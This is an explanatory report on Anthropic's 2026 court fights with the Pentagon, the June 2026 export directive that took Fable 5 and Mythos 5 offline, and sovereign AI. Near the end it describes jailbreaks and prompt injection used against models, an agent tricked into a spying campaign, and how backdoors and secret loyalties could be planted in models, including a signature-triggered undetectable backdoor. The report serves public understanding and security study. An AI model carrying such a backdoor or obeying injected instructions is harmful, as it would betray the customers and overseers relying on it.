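Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic had to bring its other claims in a trial court and chose the one in San Francisco. It filed both cases on March 9.

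| | California (Judge Lin) | Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked all three | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2 to 1 |

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin's March injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the Pentagon from switching to other suppliers by ordinary means.

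She found in her August judgment that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

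Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his risk analysis that the danger had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the two limits had been in place for two years. During that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had recorded no concern that the company was a supply chain risk.

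The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin concluded that accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the punishment, so the refusal alone could not explain it.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case:

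1. Michael's analysis of March 2 warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He repeated this in a sworn declaration on March 17.
2. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach or alter a delivered model, and that a new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.
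3. In a second declaration, on March 24, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model.

Lin replied that any maker of AI models could do that, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

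Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. Hegseth had skipped steps the law required, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government also gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

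Anthropic lost only one significant claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" and "deny"

The Washington judges reasoned differently when they refused to suspend the designation in April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They did speed up the case and, according to the law firm Jones Walker, asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

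Anthropic replied that there was no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). Two of the three judges still had concerns at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

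On September 25 they ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas writing the opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile states and other bad actors. The majority took the dictionary meanings of two of the verbs instead, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. The majority's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

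1. To "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and in doing so it controls what the product does.
2. To "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". The restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. Neither definition mentions a motive. The test is therefore "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

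*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

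Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs together with the law's history and concluded that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A common rule for reading statutes is that a general word at the end of a list takes its character from the specific words before it, and a supplier commits sabotage in secret. She also pointed out that, under the majority's definitions, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would be manipulating the product, so the government would face "not only a risk but a certainty".

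The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, and a supplier could extract data without hostile intent. But if a declared restriction counts as manipulation, it is hard to see which software suppliers fall outside the law, since most sell their products with licence terms and many build in technical limits. Suppliers would then depend mainly on the secretary choosing not to use the law against them.

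The two courts were partly answering different questions. They applied different statutes, and "subvert" suggests hostility more strongly than "manipulate" does. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, while the Washington majority was also concerned with limits already in the model at delivery. But the courts did disagree about the government's motive.

### The request for a rehearing

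On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a report on a small news site. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

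The court had not announced by late November whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been waiting for the Washington ruling.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's rulings against the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic still stand.

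### The government's case

The Pentagon's central argument is that an armed force must know its tools will work when it gives an order. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. But an officer planning the next operation might reasonably wonder what would happen if it did object.

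The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. It argued that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". AI makes the risk harder to manage because the customer cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave.

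The second argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Congress can pass laws on surveillance and weapons, and "any lawful use" leaves those laws in place. A supplier that insists on further limits is making military policy, however good its reasons. The Washington majority agreed that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

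The government also asked the judges to defer to Hegseth's prediction of danger. According to Law & Crime, its lawyers argued that courts should defer most of all to predictions about national security. That is reasonable, because an official who waited for proof of sabotage would act too late.

Finally, the government said it could not solve the problem by declining to buy Claude, because Claude could still reach military systems through other contractors. Lin found no mention of this concern in Michael's analysis, and thought ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors.

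These arguments justify moving the military to another supplier, but they do much less to justify barring Claude from the housing finance agency or telling defence contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic held that a supplier may decline to sell something and that the customer may then buy elsewhere. It never asked to approve individual operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic wanted more than the two limits, and she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

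Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons resembles a crane manufacturer's load limit, which is based on knowing where the product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave, not from second-guessing its expertise in running operations. The comparison fits the surveillance limit less well, because Claude might be very good at surveillance. Anthropic objected to that use itself, arguing that the law had not caught up.

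The wider concern is what happens to companies that disagree with the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. At a hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no. Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included retired military officers, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had said that nobody would want the F-35's maker to choose the aircraft's missions, also supported Anthropic. His support shows that someone can believe the military should decide how it uses a product and still object to this way of punishing a supplier.

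Anthropic's case has two weak points. Its claim that Claude is not reliable enough for weapons also supports Katsas's worry that nobody can fully predict the model. The term "mass surveillance" also has no agreed boundary, so someone would have to rule on hard cases. If Anthropic made those rulings, it would have some of the control over policy that the Pentagon feared.

### The effect on contracts, sales and rivals

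The measures were in full force for less than a month before Lin blocked them, but Anthropic had already lost business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

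Those losses did not reach that scale. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures. The figures therefore cannot show how much harm the full ban would have done, but they suggest that private customers did not abandon Claude over the label alone.

Accounts differ on whether the government ended its contracts with Anthropic. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases, records that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company. In California, government lawyers argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

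The label's effect on other contractors depends on how broadly they read it. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for non-defence work, and even to write software for a military system under a general licence. That assurance concerned section 3252. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling on the 2018 law, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may drop a supplier that it could legally keep.

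Rivals gained the classified work that Anthropic had been among the first to do, but it is unclear how much money moved with it. The government still sought to use Anthropic's best model, Mythos. In April, seven weeks after Trump wrote "we don't want it", White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it.

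### How the demand differed from a demand for a backdoor

The agencies in the encryption cases wanted access to other people's messages. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of Claude, and nothing in the court record suggests that it sought access to other customers' conversations or asked for a weaker public version. A backdoor harms users who do not know about it, whereas the Pentagon's demand put at risk the people the military might watch or attack.

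The dispute was also unusually public. Yahoo had to fight its surveillance orders in a secret court and could not identify itself as the challenger for five years. Anthropic could publish its refusal, sue under its own name and gather support from former generals. But publicity also helped the government, because punishing one company in public warns others, while a secret contract like RSA Security's influences only the company that signs it. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

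The government pressured Anthropic mainly through its buying power. The closest precedent is the Pentagon's reported insistence on Dual EC in certain contracts, which led Juniper to put the generator in its firewalls. A company that refused would have lost the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic also risked losing every other customer that sold to the military, under an order that the government later admitted had no legal basis.

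The Defense Production Act threat is the closest parallel to Apple's dispute with the FBI, because in both the government proposed to make a company supply a version of its product that the company objected to. The FBI went to a judge first, but Hegseth gave Anthropic three days and then chose the designation instead, so no court has decided whether the Act could force an AI company to remove its restrictions.

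Michael's risk analysis reverses the usual roles. He feared that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with a backdoor or a concealed bias. Governments that bought from Crypto AG were in that position, and a law that lets a state exclude such a supplier is sensible. But Crypto AG hid what it had done to its machines, whereas Anthropic had written its limits into the contract. On the Washington majority's reading, the 2018 law does not distinguish between hidden tampering and disclosed limits. A supplier that wants to restrict military use of its model now runs a risk by saying so, and the Pentagon has more reason to wonder about suppliers that raised no objection.

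## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the question of neutral supply

The Pentagon had defended its designation of Anthropic partly by warning that the company could switch off Claude in the middle of an operation. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for all customers because the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreigners. The models were unavailable for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic's customers learned of the government's role the same evening, whereas most governments that bought from Crypto AG never knew while they were customers that another state controlled their supplier.

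### Early access for the government

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for AI developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which it would choose with officials. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence. Trump had earlier dropped a plan for a compulsory 90-day review, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026).

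The America First Policy Institute argued that the order only standardised what companies had begun to do. OpenAI, for example, already gave trusted defenders early access to models that can hack. Early access lets the people who run banks, hospitals and power grids repair flaws before criminals can use the same models to find them. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it would have the models before most foreign defenders did. The order mentions limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but those terms are not public.

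### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations. American and British officials reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to require one company to get a licence for a particular export without public rule-making. The letter covered foreign persons anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone.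 Amazon's cloud service, which resold the models, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Since Fable and Mythos share a model, a broad enough jailbreak would have given the public Mythos's hacking skills.

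Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The test is strong evidence that the report revealed nothing unusual, though it comes from the restricted company. The government has not published its own assessment.

Officials had reasons to act before they were certain. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled human experts. In November 2025 the company had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked its coding agent into doing most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is otherwise very critical but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.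 EFF, however, thought the government was singling out a company that had defied the Pentagon.

The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority plausible but the facts murky. Export law had previously covered chips and, briefly on paper, model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export rules "a strained fit". Anthropic complied, so no judge had to decide the question.

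On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the US government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, computing capacity, and its threat reports before publication. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

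### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI received a government request rather than an order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

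OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but it came two weeks after the government had used export law against Anthropic, and OpenAI could not safely assume that the same would not happen to GPT-5.6. This is why the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. American encryption firms were in a similar position in the 1990s, when they needed officials' approval to sell strong encryption products abroad.

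The administration finished the framework in early August but has not published it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it limits employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

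The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the White House had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Foreign customers therefore still cannot read the rules that determine when, or whether, they get the next American model.

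### How customers and allies reacted

The withdrawal interrupted work at some businesses that had built Fable into their daily operations. They usually had no claim under their contracts, because the supplier was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. British users lost access along with everyone else, even though Britain had helped test Fable.

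Many commentators concluded that countries needed "sovereign AI", a loose term for national control over some mixture of computers, data and models. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Fortune that the episode had "woken everyone up" to the risk of depending on one supplier (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, since Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers. But he had been making it for years, and the June withdrawal supported it.

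Théodore Christakis, a law professor based in France, disagreed. He argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a sound or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The order's scope supports him on intent, since it covered Anthropic's foreign engineers in California as well as ministries in Paris. But it did not exempt allies, and its intent matters little to a hospital that loses its software.

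### Contracts and local data centres

The June order showed that the government can make an American provider withdraw a product. Nothing in it suggested that the government wanted to read foreign customers' conversations or change the answers they received. A foreign buyer has to worry about both losing access and this kind of interference, and assurances against one risk may do nothing about the other.

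| Assurance | If the provider's government orders a cut-off | If somebody seeks hidden access or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The order overrides it | The customer has a promise it can't check |
| Provider's service in a local data centre | The provider can still withdraw it | Data stay in the country, but the provider may still be able to reach them |
| Inspection of code or weights | No help | Inspectors may find flaws in the version they see |
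| Weights on the customer's own computers | The model keeps working, perhaps without updates | The provider can't read messages, but its training still shapes the answers |
| Domestic model | The model keeps working, but new chips may not arrive | The customer depends on its own government's restraint |

Contracts can still help with the practical damage, although they do not bind the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend including clauses on notice and transition, using at least two independent suppliers, and regularly testing a backup.

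Local hosting helps only if the customer controls the computers. A data centre in Frankfurt run by an American cloud company would have lost Fable along with every other region. Hosting also affects secrecy, because a provider that holds customer data can be ordered to hand them over, as Yahoo was. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data with Fable to investigate jailbreaks.

The Pentagon already had a better arrangement, because Anthropic could not remotely shut off Claude on classified networks. A June 2026 presidential memorandum also directed national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski give similar advice to countries that depend on American models.

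### Huawei and the limits of inspection

Britain has tried inspection more thoroughly than almost any other country. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury to reassure the government about the products it sold to British phone companies. Huawei paid for the centre, but the staff had British security clearances and could read the products' source code. From 2014, a board led by a senior GCHQ official supervised the centre.

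The centre found many defects. In one product for mobile base stations it counted 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, the encryption library, some of them old and vulnerable. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

It was harder to show that the code inspected in Banbury matched the code running in the network. A computer runs a translated version of the source code, and Huawei's process for producing that version was so complicated that inspectors struggled to reproduce it. They could therefore learn little about the equipment in use by inspecting the source code. Juniper's customers would have faced the same problem if they had inspected ScreenOS before the intruder changed it.

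In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that, even with the inspections, they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement parts. In July the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

AI reverses part of the difficulty. A customer that holds a model's weights can compute a short fingerprint of the file to confirm it is running the same file that somebody tested. But inspectors can't tell from the weights how the model will behave, and a customer of a hosted model usually can't check even the file.

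### Kaspersky's transparency centres

The case of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, went further than Huawei's in some ways. Antivirus software has to examine every file on a computer, may send suspicious ones to its maker and receives constant updates. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, partly because Russian law lets intelligence agencies compel companies to help them. The next month, the New York Times reported that Israeli spies had watched Russian government hackers use the software to search for American secrets. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy.

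The company then offered to let outsiders review its source code and updates. It opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland, whose neutral image Crypto AG had also relied on. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned the sale of Kaspersky's software in the United States and, from late September, updates to it. The department reasoned that the company was subject to Russian jurisdiction and that no measure it had proposed would remove the risk. Officials published no proof that Kaspersky had knowingly cooperated with Russian intelligence.

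Kaspersky's departure from the American market showed that a supplier acting openly and lawfully can use an update to replace one security program with another on its customers' computers. In September 2024, a final update removed Kaspersky's software from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's product. Kaspersky said it had notified customers by email, but many were surprised.

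The American reasoning was sound, because code review cannot show what a government will order next year, but it also applies to American suppliers. A French official who followed the Commerce Department's logic would consider Anthropic's jurisdiction and the events of June 12, and would give little weight to the company's good intentions.

### Nvidia and the Clipper chip

China applied this reasoning to an American company in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator had some grounds for suspicion, because a bill in Congress would have required exported AI chips to contain a way of verifying their location.

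Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered on August 5 with a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access creates a weakness that others can exploit, and urged American policymakers not to require such access. He also distinguished hidden controls from tools that a customer chooses to use, such as remote diagnostics.

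Nvidia's argument against backdoors is good engineering advice and fits what happened at Juniper. It gives buyers limited assurance, though, because Nvidia was partly asking Congress not to pass a law, which concedes that Congress could. The Clipper chip is also a convenient example, since the government announced it and the public rejected it. Crypto AG would have been a less comfortable one. China's authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, but they also want buyers for Chinese chips and published no evidence of a backdoor, so their response doesn't show that they found one.

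### Open weights and domestic models

A downloaded model is the only one of these products that would have kept working through an order like June's. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The American framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

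Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to serve it, so most users will reach it through a cloud company, which another government can regulate. Moonshot may also keep the next version private. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and buy enough computers to run them. They estimate this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

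Training a leading model domestically is far more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a leading training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an index of national AI projects, about 70% of which had a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners were American. Countries that build a national data centre often come to depend on American chips instead of American models.

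A domestic supplier can be dishonest too, as when a second Swiss firm sold insecure cipher equipment to Switzerland's own government. But a government can inspect a domestic supplier and change the laws it works under, and it can do neither with a supplier in California.

### Chinese providers under the same tests

The best open models are Chinese, so a country that wants protection from the US government may end up relying on a company subject to the Chinese government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights, and the Chinese government denies that it makes companies spy abroad. American law can also compel secret help, as Yahoo discovered. But Yahoo could contest specific orders in court, and Anthropic has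 won against the Pentagon before one federal judge. A Chinese company has no comparable prospect of defeating its government in an independent court.

The law matters most when a Chinese company runs the service. DeepSeek, for example, has told users of its app that it stores their data in China. A bank that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own offline computers sends the company nothing, although training could still have given the model a bias or a hidden trigger.

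The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested such models. It reported in September 2025 that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, against 8% for the American ones. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. These are good reasons for caution, but weak safeguards are different from a deliberate backdoor, and CAISI reported no backdoor.

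In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

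CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June directive and promotes American exports, so a foreign reader might want a second opinion on its assessments. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing on leading models. CAISI still published the Kimi assessment six weeks later. If the instruction stood, foreign buyers may now find it easier to get official American test results for Chinese models than for American ones.

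American companies face the same choice as foreign governments, and many have picked Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building better open American models.

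Their worry about removal is reasonable, given British phone companies' experience with Huawei. But the recommendation is stricter than the evidence supports if it treats a model running on an American company's own computers the same as a service run from Beijing. In July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, had asked officials to treat those two cases differently. It accepted tougher rules for models that a foreign adversary's companies control or operate remotely, but not for public weights that Americans host themselves.

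### Is neutral supply still possible?

The June withdrawal can be read as evidence that no company under a powerful state's law can be neutral. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. It had also said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Woodward and Rogoyski expect officials to use the power again and compare it with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because a promise never to use such a power is hard to believe.

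The other reading emphasizes how quickly the government retreated. The fight over encryption exports lasted most of the 1990s, whereas these controls lasted 18 days. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. On this reading, the government can't often cut off access to American AI if it wants the world to use it.

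Domestic harm does limit the use of such orders, but the June withdrawal probably exaggerated that limit. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the order also took the models away from American companies, which had good reason to complain to Washington. If a provider could verify nationality, American companies would keep their access, and a later order might meet much less resistance at home. American organisations also got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did.

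The commercial limit also protects foreign customers as a group much better than any one of them. American companies would lose a large part of their business if Washington cut off all foreign customers, but almost nothing if it cut off one Brazilian ministry. The ministry can reasonably believe that Anthropic or OpenAI wants to keep serving it, but unless it has a copy of a model that it can run itself, it also has to trust that Washington will never have a reason to single it out.

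## Can an AI model carry a hidden backdoor, and would anyone find it?

A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can ignore a foreign export order, but it still has to trust whoever trained the model. Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read a program, so the weights could contain a hidden behaviour, much as Crypto AG's machines contained weak ciphers. Researchers have repeatedly planted such behaviour in language models to study it, but there is no publicly documented case of a security agency doing so in a commercial model.

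### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor in a cipher lets someone read messages, whereas a backdoor in a model changes what the model does. Some model backdoors depend on a trigger, such as a phrase or a company's name. A programming model might normally write sound code but leave a security hole when a file contains that name.

The other kind is a standing bias towards one party's interests, which researchers call a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as an orientation that somebody intentionally gives a model without disclosing it to the model's users, operators or auditors. The beneficiary could be a state, a company or a single executive. A loyalty might appear only in rare circumstances or affect every conversation. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists three attacks that most concern its author, including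 a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, without needing a password. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, wrote that models may become capable of this in the near future. They worried less about plain political slant, because ordinary testing can find it.

An instruction that the provider publishes is not a backdoor, since customers can read it and switch providers. A provider's ordinary access to the conversations on its computers is not a backdoor either. The provider may have to hand them over under a court order, as Yahoo did, but that exposes the customer's text without changing the model's behaviour.

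With this access, a company hosting a model also has little need for a hidden trigger, since it can already read the messages and change the system prompt in minutes. A trigger is most useful where the supplier loses control of the model after delivery, for example on a customer's own computers or a classified network. The government's lawyers had this situation in mind when they accused Anthropic of being able to "poison" a future version of Claude.

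It can be hard to tell whether anyone intended a bias. In July 2025 people found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had built it. If that is right, Grok had no secret loyalty by the definition above, but users got the same answers they would have got if the bias had been intended.

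### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The strongest theoretical result is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key, which lets it tell any applicant how to alter a few insignificant digits of the application so that the classifier approves the loan.

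One version of the backdoor works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a check that changes the classifier's answer when the small details of an input contain a valid signature. Cryptographers believe forging a signature is infeasible, so the bank could compare the honest and altered versions for years without finding an input on which they differ. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one. In this respect the backdoor is a NOBUS ("nobody but us") design, like the Dual EC random-number generator. The guarantee holds only against a tester who sends inputs and reads the answers, so an inspector with the weights might notice the added check.

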